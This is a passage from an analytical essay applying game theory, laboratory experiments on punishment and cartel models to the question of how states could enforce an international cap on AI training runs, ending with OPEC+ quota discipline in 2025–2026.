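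But people can also free ride on a fund by letting others pay into it. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to explain when a fund can last. The Vienna experiment used rules much like the model's. Paying into the fund cost half a unit, and each payer added 1 unit to the fine on every offender. If the fund fined only those who gave nothing to the other players, a student could give to them, skip the fund and save half a unit without risking a fine. Everyone had that incentive, so the fund should have stayed empty. If the fund also fined those who skipped it, a student who did so saved half a unit but lost 1 unit for each other payer. Once three students were paying, none of them gained by stopping, because even one who withheld both payments would save 1.5 units and lose 2 in fines.

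The students behaved largely as this arithmetic predicts. When the fund also fined those who did not pay into it, six of nine groups settled on the game with the fund, compared with none of nine when it did not. About a third of students chose the fund at the start in both versions. By the last round, 63 percent chose it with this extra fine and 19 percent without it. Students contributed to the other players in 88 percent of all decisions with the extra fine, compared with 49 percent without it.

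Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found the same pattern in 20 groups of five, playing for sums of about half a euro. In the first ten rounds, only free riders risked a fine. In the next 15, people who contributed but did not help to punish risked one too. The change made no significant difference in groups that had only individual punishment, but in groups with a punishment fund, payments into it rose sharply. When both methods were available, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

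A fund's stability costs members money, because they pay into it whether or not anyone cheats. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, average earnings in groups that had only a fund fell by about a third once it began to fine non-payers. The students in Vienna earned almost as much with the fund (4.46 units a round) as with individual punishment (4.49), because there was more free riding under individual punishment.

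In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran found that people voluntarily sustained a penalty scheme at high levels as long as the effort required was small compared with the value of the public good. A treaty secretariat with a few dozen inspectors might meet that condition, but an embargo on a large economy would not.

### How far the results apply to governments

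Much of the punishment in these experiments comes from anger, which gives people a reason to punish even without profit. Leaders and voters get angry too, but a training run that exceeds a computing limit has no visible victims and may provoke less anger than an invasion or a chemical attack. The students in the experiments also spent their own money and answered to nobody. None of the experiments included anything like the pressure a government faces from exporters and voters, who could push it to punish or to hold back.

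The sums were tiny. Fining a free rider in Vienna cost five cents, and the Zurich students earned about $32 on average for two hours. The wording may also have signaled to students what a good group member would do, since the instructions in Vienna used the word "punishment" and Traulsen and colleagues called their fund "police". The share of students who punished is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many states would.

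All players also had the same resources and paid the same price to punish, but a treaty violator might be the largest economy in the group, able to do far more damage than it suffers and to keep doing it for years. The retaliation that ruined cooperation in the laboratory was mild by comparison. Anonymity made punishment safer for the students than it is for states, which cannot hide their sanctions from the target. It also made punishment less rewarding, because the students could not earn a reputation for toughness as a government can.

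Comparisons within an experiment are a better guide than the raw levels, particularly when incentives rather than feelings explain the result. Incentives explain, for example, why funds collapse when they leave non-payers unpunished. In the ten-state example, a state saves 2.8 by skipping its equal share, so a fine of 3 that was sure to be imposed would make paying the better choice whatever the others did.

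Students in Vienna could leave the game and take a small, safe payment instead. In the model by Sigmund and colleagues, free riders won unless players had this option. With it, people withdrew when free riders took over, and cooperation could start again among those who came back. A state can refuse to sign an AI treaty, but it cannot escape the danger if another state builds an uncontrollable system.

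In the experiments, the computer deducted the fine from non-payers, so no one had to make them hand it over. A state that had refused to pay into the fund could also refuse to pay the fine, and other members would have to take it by force or withhold something in return.

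## Repeated games and the threat to punish those who do not punish

Governments deal with one another for decades, so a state that does not help punish a violator this year may want something from the enforcers next year. Researchers can study how much this matters using repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and each can respond to what the others did before.

### What repetition makes possible

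In the earlier example, two states that choose only once whether to restrain their AI programs or race will both race, so each gets 1 point instead of 3. Now suppose they choose every year, with no fixed end, and each promises to show restraint until the other races, and then to race forever. A state that breaks its promise gains 1 point that year (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3).

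Whether the gain of 1 outweighs the later losses depends on the state's discount factor, *δ*, the value it places today on a point due next year. Those losses amount to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, which exceeds the gain once *δ* is above one-third. Two governments that care even moderately about the future would therefore keep to the arrangement.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the example, a state can always guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by racing, so an arrangement that gives each state 3 qualifies.

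The simplest version of the folk theorem allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version that excludes such threats. It requires strategies to be subgame-perfect, meaning that no player would ever gain by departing from its strategy alone, even after somebody had broken the rules. This version holds for any game with two players. With more players, it holds if the game allows them to be rewarded and punished differently enough, because the group may have to reward individual members for having punished.

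The theorem shows only what is possible. Racing every year is also subgame-perfect, because neither state gains by being the only one to stop. The theorem also assumes that the game has no known end. If both states knew that 2040 was the last year, they would race that year because nobody could punish them afterwards. Restraint in 2039 would then earn them nothing in 2040, so they would race in 2039 too, and so on back to the start. However, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long but finite game, a slight chance that an opponent is irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat can sustain cooperation.

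### One rule for every level

Elster objected that somebody has to punish the workers who fail to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin describe how earlier proofs of the folk theorem dealt with this problem through an endless chain of threats. Players punish a cheat because the others would punish them if they didn't, the others would do so because they too fear punishment, and so on. This works if players do not discount the future at all. If they do, each level of punishment may have to be harsher than the one before, and there is a limit to how much a group can hurt one of its members.

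Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that punishments need not escalate. A group of *n* players needs only *n* + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each player, so the ten states and the violator need twelve. A given state faces the same punishment whether it exceeded the cap, stayed out of the sanctions on another state or resisted its own penalty. If it resists, the others restart its punishment. Abreu showed that if players can sustain a course of action by any subgame-perfect threats, however elaborate, they can also sustain it with plans this simple.

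A treaty could express the idea in one rule: every party must keep the cap and must join in punishing any party that has broken this rule. A state that does not join in a punishment breaks the rule, and so does a state that declines to punish it. Because the rule refers to itself, it covers every further failure to punish without more drafting, whereas Axelrod's metanorm only penalized those who let a cheat go.

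The rule requires states to know who has broken it. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that cooperation can survive in communities whose members keep changing partners, even when each member knows only its own past dealings. But the method is crude, because a member that meets a cheat starts cheating too, and the cheating spreads until nobody cooperates. States can usually be more selective, because they can see which other parties have declared an embargo. They may find it harder to tell whether a state that declared one is quietly letting shipments through.

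### The ten-state example with a future

Suppose the treaty is worth 1 a year to each of the ten states for as long as it lasts, and that it collapses if any of them abstains from punishing a violator. The other nine would stop the present violation anyway, so a state gets its 10 from that whatever it does. By abstaining, it saves its share of 2.8 now and loses 1 in every later year, which is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. It does better to pay if

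*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2.8, or *δ* ≥ 2.8/3.8 ≈ 0.74.

A government with a discount factor of 0.9 values the treaty's future at 9 points and readily sanctions the violator, while one with a discount factor of 0.7 values it at only 2.3 and abstains. If the sanctions had to last two years and the government lost 2.8 points each year, it would take part only with a discount factor of at least 0.84. A government that considered only its last two years in office would abstain however patient it was, because it would count at most 2 points of future benefit.

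A state that would abstain from punishing a violator in a single round can therefore have good reason to join in when the game is repeated. This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that one abstention would end the treaty.

### When the punishers would rather forgive

Suppose one state abstains and the other nine stop the violation without it. If the nine then ended the treaty, each would lose 1 point a year and gain nothing. The abstainer can point this out and propose that they overlook its abstention. All ten would be better off if they agreed, and if the abstainer expects them to agree, the threat to end the treaty will not deter it from abstaining.

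Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to much of the theory built on the folk theorem. Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single player would back out of alone, but it allows threats that all the players would prefer to abandon together. Players who could negotiate the original agreement can also renegotiate after a breach. Farrell and Maskin therefore called an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof only if it never prescribes a future that every player likes less than some other future the same agreement allows. An agreement to restrain until someone races and then race forever fails this test, because after a breach both states would rather return to restraint and get 3 a year than keep racing and get 1.

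Two states can pass the test with a punishment that benefits the punisher. After a breach, the offender shows restraint for one year while the other state races, and then both return to restraint. In that year the offender gets 0 and the punisher gets 4, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving. A breach gains a state 1 point in the first year but loses it 3 in the next, so the threat deters any state with a discount factor above one-third. Such a state would also prefer to accept the punishment after a breach, because refusing would restart it. Under an AI treaty, however, Guzman's objection applies, because the injured state would respond to an illegal training run with one of its own.

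Sanctions are less vulnerable to renegotiation while the violation continues. The ten states together lose 28 by imposing them but gain 100, so they have no joint reason to call them off. Once the training run has finished, sanctions can only discourage the next violator, and the ten may be tempted to settle rather than lose the 28. The same is true of penalties on abstainers, which would usually come after the emergency has passed.

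### Barrett's limit on full cooperation

Renegotiation becomes a greater obstacle as the group grows, at least when states punish by withdrawing their own cooperation. In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett used this to formally prove Olson's conjecture that only small groups can fully cooperate without outside enforcement. He found that the size limit depends on the problem, so three countries can be too many for one problem and 200 few enough for another.

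The model has *N* identical countries that each cooperate or defect. If *z* of them cooperate, every defector gets *bz* and every cooperator gets *dz* − *c*. Each country that cooperates adds *b* to a defector's payoff and *d* to a cooperator's, and *c* is the cost of cooperating. Barrett assumes that *c* is larger than *d* and *d* is at least as large as *b*. In a single round, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

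The punishment is the one that worked for two states. A country that defected must cooperate for one round while all the others defect. Each of the others then gets *b*, because only the offender is cooperating. If they forgave it instead and everyone cooperated, each would get *dN* − *c*. They are willing to punish only if *b* ≥ *dN* − *c*, which means

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

Each extra country increases what the punishers lose by suspending cooperation, but they still get only *b* while they punish. Above a certain number of countries, the punishers do better by forgiving. Barrett assumes that countries barely discount the future, so impatience does not explain this limit.

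To see an odd consequence of the limit, suppose ten states are considering a treaty and each state's restraint is worth 1 to every state, so *b* and *d* are both 1.

| Cost of restraint to each state | Gain to each state if all ten restrain | What each state gets while punishing | Most states that can sustain full restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
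| 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

All ten states can sustain the treaty only if they gain almost nothing from it. When restraint takes little sacrifice and the treaty is worth most, they would be too eager to restore it after a breach to punish the violator. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997), an earlier version of the same paper, includes a case in which 150 countries can all cooperate, where each gives up 149 by cooperating and receives 150.

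The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, and that sanctions are rarely needed. The political scientist George Downs and colleagues replied that compliance is high because most treaties demand little. To examine why treaties fail, Barrett assumed that every state keeps its word. When *b* equals *d*, as in the table, this did not change how many countries could cooperate fully. A norm of keeping promises does not bind states that never join, and a threat strong enough to keep states in a treaty is also strong enough to make them comply, because a state can do no more damage by breaking the treaty than by leaving it.

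Treaties can use punishments other than the one in this model. Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with deterring free riding by restricting trade between members and non-members. A cap on AI training could also use trade restrictions or frozen assets, which do not require the punishers to abandon their own restraint. Barrett's limit would not apply directly to these punishments, but the question behind it would still matter, which is whether the punishers, acting together, would do better by forgiving the violator.

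### A laboratory test

Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested Barrett's model with 40 students in Oslo. In each round, every student could keep a sum of money or give all of it to a project that paid 3 units to every member of the group. Giving cost 6, 12 or 21 units. Groups had five or ten members. After each round there was a 90 percent chance of another, so nobody knew when the game would end. Sessions lasted 12 rounds on average and as many as 48.

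With these payoffs, the theory predicts that three students will give when giving costs 6, five when it costs 12 and seven when it costs 21. Surprisingly, the predicted number rises with the cost of giving and does not depend on the size of the group. In some sessions, the experimenters explained the predicted solution and randomly chose the predicted number of students as "signatories".

| Group size | Cost of giving | Predicted share who give | Observed, no explanation | Observed, solution explained |
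|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 60% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 | 12 | 100% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 12 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 21 | 70% | 23% | 24% |

Both predictions failed. Students gave less often when giving cost more, even after the experimenters told them how to play the predicted solution. Larger groups had more contributors, and a larger share of their members gave at the higher of the two costs tested in both group sizes.

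This counts against the model as a description of how people behave, but less clearly against the argument about renegotiation. The students could not talk to one another, so they could not propose forgiving anyone. Theorists disagree about whether this matters, since players might see the case for forgiveness without discussing it. The students also cared about more than money. Those who said they had given more weight to the climate, the stated theme of the experiment, contributed far more often, although their choices could not affect the climate. Giving nothing is also always a solution of the game, and the theory of renegotiation does not exclude it. Governments negotiating a treaty can talk and have much more at stake, so they may resemble Barrett's countries more than the students did.

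### Ways around the limit

A smaller group within a large one might be willing to punish a cheater that the large group would be too eager to forgive. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Bretteville Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares one global climate treaty with two regional ones. As Hagen and Eisenack (2014) summarize the model, the countries are identical, and each can join only its own region's agreement. When a country cheats, only the other members in its region suspend their cooperation. Two regional agreements can then sustain cooperation among more countries than a single global one.

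When restraint costs 4, a single treaty can keep only five of the ten states in the table, but all ten can take part if they form two groups of five. If one state cheats, the other four in its group stop restraining themselves for a year, while the offender and the other group restrain themselves. Six states are then restraining themselves, so each of the four punishers gets 6. Forgiving the offender would also give each of them 6 (10 − 4), so they have no reason to forgive.

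The five states in the other group keep restraining themselves and get 2 each instead of 6, so they would gladly pay the punishers to stop. Barrett considered letting only some countries punish and rejected the idea for this reason. If the nine states other than the offender can make payments to one another, they will choose whatever gives them the most in total. In the example, they get 54 by forgiving and only 34 by punishing. Regional punishment therefore works only if the states that suffer from it cannot pay the punishers to stop.

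Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their main model, members of a community interact in pairs, and each can make an effort that benefits the other. If everyone can see what everyone does, the possibility of renegotiation does not reduce cooperation. A member that cheats must make an effort for its next partner and get nothing in return, while all the other pairs carry on as usual. The partner gains from this punishment, so it has no reason to forgive the cheater, and nobody else loses anything.

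When members see only their own dealings, pairs can secretly agree to drop a punishment. A violator under embargo would have the same motive to seek such an agreement with each enforcer separately. These agreements reduce cooperation in the model, but the proportion lost approaches zero as the community grows. Even with private dealings, renegotiation does not reduce cooperation when one party deals with many others who talk among themselves, such as a firm with several workers who would all quit if it cheated one of them.

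The results differ from Barrett's mainly because Ali and colleagues' players do favors for individual partners, so they can stop helping a cheat and go on helping one another. In Barrett's model, restraint is a public good, and countries cannot deny its benefits to an offender without losing those benefits themselves. A treaty on AI would therefore need to be linked to something its members can withhold from one state at a time, such as trade or access to chips.

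With such a link, the ten states could punish an abstainer without ending the treaty. Suppose an abstainer saves 2.8 this year and must pay 3.6 next year, which gives each of the other nine 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payment is worth 3.24 today, more than the abstainer saved. The nine would rather collect the payment than forgive it. Suppose they also suspend some trade with the abstainer until the year after it pays. It will pay if that trade is worth at least 0.4 a year to it, because 0.4 in every later year is worth 3.6 today. The nine must still be willing to suspend the trade if it refuses, which is easier if they lose little by it.

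### A violation that ends the game

All these schemes punish a state after it has broken the rule, so they assume that it will still depend on the others. A state that secretly trained a far more capable AI system might gain a military or economic lead so large that the others could no longer punish it. It would then be like a player in the last round, with no later punishment to fear.

This possibility also weakens a government's reason to help enforce the treaty. The discount factor combines the government's patience with the chance that the treaty will still exist next year. In the ten-state example, a government that values a point next year at 0.95 today will contribute its share of 2.8 points only if it thinks the treaty has at least a 78 percent chance of surviving each year (the minimum discount factor of 0.74 divided by 0.95). If it expected a one-in-four chance each year that a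 state would break out and end the treaty, it would abstain.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an agreement between two states, a leader and a follower, to pause the development of frontier AI. Either state can secretly resume. If inspectors discover this within a certain period, called the response window, the other state can punish the violator by restarting its own program, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. If they discover it later or never, the breakout succeeds and the game ends, so punishment is no longer possible.

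Call the payoff from compliance *C*, from a successful breakout *T* and from a race *R*. Inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so the chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A state prefers to comply if *C* is at least as large as its average payoff from trying to break out:

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* + e^(−*mw*) × *T*.

Rearranged, this gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

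*m* ≥ (1/*w*) × ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed for deterrence. Both states also have to want the agreement, so monitoring must not cost either state more than *C* − *R*, its gain from cooperating instead of racing.

In Gan's main example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2 and *R* is 1. The window is 12 months at the start, and a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter. But both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program started later would catch up faster. The follower's window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the two states has not changed. In month 18.9 the window falls below 6.9 months, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule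 the agreement out from the start.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first once the pause ended on schedule. The broader point seems sound: if computing power keeps growing during a pause, the time to respond to a breach will shrink.

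The response must also be credible. In the main example, a state that discovers a breakout gets 1 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Gan also ran the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather let the follower win than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made a race safe enough.

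Gan's game has only two states, so the injured state cannot leave the response to anyone else. To illustrate what happens with more parties, which Gan's model does not cover, suppose that when inspectors detect a breach, the other parties respond in time with probability *r*. A state gets 10 if it complies, 4 if its breach is detected and the others respond in time, and 40 if it breaks out. If a response is certain, the state complies when the chance of detection is at least 30/36, or 83 percent. With a 12-month window, that requires 0.149 findings a month. If a response is not certain, the chance of detection multiplied by *r* must be at least 83 percent.

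| Chance that others respond to a detected breach | Chance of detection needed | Findings needed per month, with a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 0.149 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.175 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.217 |
| 85% | 98% | 0.328 |
| Below 83% | More than 100% | No amount is enough |

If the others respond to fewer than 83 percent of detected breaches, even perfect inspections cannot deter a breakout. The threshold, (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), depends on how tempting a breakout is, and it is only 32 percent with the payoffs in Gan's main example.

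A threshold of 83 percent would be hard to reach if each state waited for another to act. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten states, where the burden of filing a complaint was a quarter of the benefit, somebody filed one only 79 percent of the time. Waiting also uses up the time available to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement ends at month 18.9 if there is no delay in responding, at month 14.8 if the delay is one month, and at month 10.9 if it is two.

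A decisive breakout would give the other states more reason to act, because they would lose more by letting it succeed. But in the volunteer's dilemma where each of ten states would lose 30 if nobody acted, and a state that acted would lose 28, the chance that anyone would act was only 7 percent.

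## Cartel models and the size of a stable group of enforcers

States that want a violator punished can form a group to share the burden, but each state must decide whether to join. Economists first worked out how large such a group would be by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to sell less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel also get the higher price.

### Why firms outside a cartel earn more

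d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modeled an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. The cartel sets the price that maximizes its members' joint profit, and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. An outsider always earns more than a member, because only members hold back output that they could sell at a profit. The economist George Stigler had noticed in 1950 that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" for the same reason.

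This seems to imply that every member should leave. But when a member leaves, the price falls, and the loss from the lower price may outweigh the gain from selling more. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. If each member of a cartel of *k* firms earns *M*(*k*) and each outsider earns *O*(*k*), the two conditions are

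*O*(*k* − 1) ≤ *M*(*k*) and *M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*).

In the paper's example, making *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2, and with ten firms, customers buy 10(1 − *p*) units at price *p*. The table gives the resulting profits, scaled so that each firm earns 100 without a cartel.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 |
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
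| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | none |

In this market of ten firms, three is the only stable cartel size. A member of a three-firm cartel earns 102.3 and would earn 102.0 if it left, while an outsider earns 104.7 and would earn 104.2 if it joined. A cartel of all ten firms would raise everyone's profit by a third, but any member could earn 157.2 by leaving.

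d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. If there are so many firms that one departure has no effect on the price, no cartel is stable. A member stays only if its exit would change what the others do.

### From cartels to treaties

Carraro and Siniscalco applied a similar test to pollution treaties in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1991) and found that stable coalitions exist but few countries join them. Barrett did the same for such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. He got the same result from a second model, a repeated game with renegotiation.

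The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example of Barrett's approach with ten identical countries. Signatories choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each of the other countries chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

| Signatories | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
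| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 |
| 10 | 20,000 | none |

The third country gets 4,600 whether it signs or not, and the model assumes that it signs. A fourth would get 5,600 by signing and 6,200 by staying out. So three countries sign, and they achieve only about 12 percent of what all ten could gain by cooperating.

Each signatory stays because the others would cut pollution less if it left. This punishment is credible because easing their cuts would be in the remaining signatories' own interest, but it is mild. In a large coalition, each member makes deep and expensive cuts, so leaving saves it a great deal, while the others ease their own cuts only slightly in response.

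*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) shows that with costs and benefits of this form, the coalition never exceeds three countries, however large the potential gains. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon 2012) includes a simpler case that makes the reason clearer. Each country either restrains itself fully or not at all. One country's restraint is worth 1 to every country and costs that country *c*. A coalition gains from restraint only if it has at least *c* members, so the stable size is *c*, rounded up to a whole number. Participation is therefore highest when the gain from full cooperation is smallest, as in Barrett's repeated game. If *c* is 9, nine of ten countries join, but if *c* is 2, only two do, because those two would restrain themselves whether or not anyone else did. *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*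 (Karp and Zhao 2006) concludes that in this standard model treaties are effective "only when they are unimportant".

### Three pay and seven watch

The ten-state example works the same way. Suppose the members of an enforcing group split the cost equally and punish the violator only if this benefits the group. A group of two would lose by acting, but each member of a group of three would net 0.67, so three states will act.

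If one of the three leaves, the other two stop punishing and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.67, so the group is internally stable. Any of the seven other states would give up 7 and net 3 by joining, but it gets 10 by staying out, so the group is also externally stable. No larger group lasts, because any member could leave and the rest would still punish.

In a pollution treaty, most of the pollution continues if the coalition is small. Here, three enforcers stop the violation completely, so the ten states together gain 72 (100 minus 28) however many of them share the cost. The three enforcers share 2 of this and the seven abstainers get the other 70. But the punishment ends if any of the three withdraws, for example after an election brings in a new government. And if the cost turns out to be 31 instead of 28, the three lose by continuing and need a fourth member.

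The tests also do not determine which three states will enforce the treaty. There are 120 possible trios, and each state prefers one that does not include it. A group with no members also passes the tests, because a single state that joined would achieve nothing alone. Harstad cites research suggesting that even weak organizations can solve this coordination problem, which seems plausible for governments that meet regularly.

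Without coordination, a large enough group of enforcers is much less likely to form. Suppose each state decides independently whether to join, and those that join must carry out the punishment if there are at least three of them. As in the volunteer's dilemma, states are indifferent between joining and staying out when each joins with a certain probability. Here that probability is 3.7 percent, which makes the chance that three or more join only about half a percent.

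### What could make the group larger

The result assumes that members decide whether to punish after they know how many have joined. Karp and Zhao found that if a treaty instead fixes its members' effort before countries decide whether to join, typically nobody joins. If the enforcers promised to punish the violator however few of them remained, each could leave without endangering the punishment, and the group would fall apart.

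The tests also assume that when one state leaves, nobody else does. A farsighted state would consider how many others would leave after it. In the FAO's example, a country that left a coalition of five would initially gain, but the remaining four would not be stable. Another would leave, and the first country would then receive 6,200 outside a coalition of three, instead of the 7,000 it had as a member of the original five. Coalitions of five can therefore last, and by the same reasoning so can coalitions of eight. In Karp and Zhao's analysis, however, foresight only stops large coalitions from falling apart. Several countries must be able to join together to form one.

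Foresight does not enlarge the group in the ten-state example. A state that leaves a group of four knows that the other three will keep punishing, so it gets the full 10, which is more than any member gets. Foresight could help if a larger group imposed heavier sanctions and the abstainers valued the difference.

Carraro and Siniscalco considered paying outsiders to join. In the FAO's example, three signatories could pay a fourth enough to raise its benefit to 6,200 and still have 5,400 each, up from 4,600. But each of the original three could then get 6,200 by leaving, so the 1993 version of Carraro and Siniscalco's paper concludes that expansion requires some commitment to stay. Payments would not enlarge the group in the case of the ten states, because a fourth enforcer would want 7 to join and its share would save the other three a total of only 7.

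Costs that fall sharply at some point may have more effect. In Karp and Simon's analysis, a country that joins loses by raising its effort to the members' level and gains when all the members respond by doing more. The gain is usually too small to support more than three members, but that result assumes the marginal cost of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate. If the marginal cost levels off over some range, one more member can prompt a large increase in everyone's effort, and the stable coalition can be arbitrarily large. An embargo might fit this description if it achieved little until the last major supplier joined.

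Karp and Zhao propose letting members pay a fine instead of restraining themselves, with the proceeds shared equally among the members. Suppose restraint costs a state 4 and is worth 1 to each of ten states, so a member gains 3 by not restraining itself. If all ten join and the fine is 3.34, a member that pays gets a tenth back and loses 3.01, which is more than it gains, so it prefers restraint. With nine members, it gets a ninth back and loses only 2.97, so it prefers to pay. One departure would therefore end everyone's restraint, which gives all ten a reason to stay. Without the fine, only four would join. A minimum-participation clause has much the same effect. The scheme assumes that members pay the fine, and a slight error in estimating the cost of restraint would ruin it. If one member did leave, the other nine would also be tempted to raise the fine and keep restraining themselves.

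Unequal stakes can reduce the number of enforcers needed, but they don't determine which states will enforce. If one state valued stopping the violator at 20 and the other nine valued it at 9 each, the first could act with a single partner, because their combined stake would be 29. But four of the smaller states would also form a stable group, so the state with the most to gain has a reason to contribute nothing and hope that they act.

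The small coalitions these models predict fit some of the evidence poorly. Karp and Simon cite laboratory studies that moderately support the prediction of low participation, but many real treaties have far more than three members. Some of those treaties require little of their members, and others may have grown through repeated negotiation. In the model in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Sakamoto and Karp 2019), patient countries can reach an effective agreement after several short-lived failures, without sanctions or rewards. States trying to stop a training run that will finish in a few months would not have time for several failures.

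### How cartels punish cheats

In these models, a firm that joins the cartel does as the group decides. Members of real cartels often cheat, and Stigler explained in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) why this is hard to stop. A firm can give one customer a secret discount, and its rivals notice only that they are losing sales, which also happens by chance. Stigler thought the ideal safeguard was for buyers to open sealed bids in public, so that everyone could see who had bid less.

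Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms see only the market price, which may fall because somebody oversold or because demand was weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete freely for a fixed period. In the model, nobody ever cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to fight these wars even though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

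Each firm in a cartel joins a price war out of self-interest, because once the others are competing freely, holding back its own output would only lose it sales. But a price war hurts loyal members as well as the cheat. A penalty aimed only at the cheat spares the others, but someone has to impose it. Under an AI treaty, a return to racing would resemble a price war, while cutting off the violator's chip supply would be a targeted penalty.

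Saudi Arabia chose something close to a price war in 1985. For several years it had cut its own oil output to support prices while other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, sold more than their quotas. By the summer of 1985 it was producing less than a quarter of what it had in 1980. It then more than doubled its output, and the price fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 by mid-1986. OPEC agreed on new quotas in December 1986. The low price hurt the quota-breakers, but it also hurt members that had complied, and Saudi Arabia itself. It is debatable whether this was punishment, because Saudi Arabia had lost most of its sales by supporting the price and had good reason to stop, whatever the effect on other members.

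The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners founded in 1927, handled cheating more gently. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001). The institute standardized the terms of sale, which made secret discounts easier to spot, but it did not set prices or output. Some refiners cheated anyway, but the others limited their retaliation and did not start an all-out price war. At the meetings, a refiner could explain conduct that looked suspicious, and the others could decide whether it was cheating before they responded. Good information and regular discussion seem to have let the refiners manage with mild penalties. Such penalties are adequate when a single act of cheating does little damage, but a single illegal training run may do a lot.

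### OPEC's discipline in 2025 and 2026

OPEC+, which joins OPEC with Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers, has recently used both kinds of punishment. In 2025, eight of its members reversed earlier production cuts faster than planned. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Saudi Arabia wanted to punish Iraq and Kazakhstan for exceeding their quotas. If so, this was a mild price war that also affected members that had kept to their quotas.

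The group also penalizes individual offenders by requiring a member that has overproduced to make up for it by producing less later. In June 2026, seven members reaffirmed that they would fully compensate for any overproduction since January 2024 and extended the deadline to the end of December, according to Kazakov (2026, *OPEC+ countries will compensate for oil overproduction until the end of 2026*, published by the Russian state outlet Vesti). The offender has to carry out this penalty on itself. Even full compliance only gives back the extra barrels, so the penalty is a weak deterrent.

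The United Arab Emirates avoided both by leaving OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026, after 59 years in OPEC. It said it wanted to prioritize expanding its production capacity, as reported in Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) describes years of growing tension before the decision. In September the UAE pumped 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its May quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The state oil company disputes the data but has not supplied its own.

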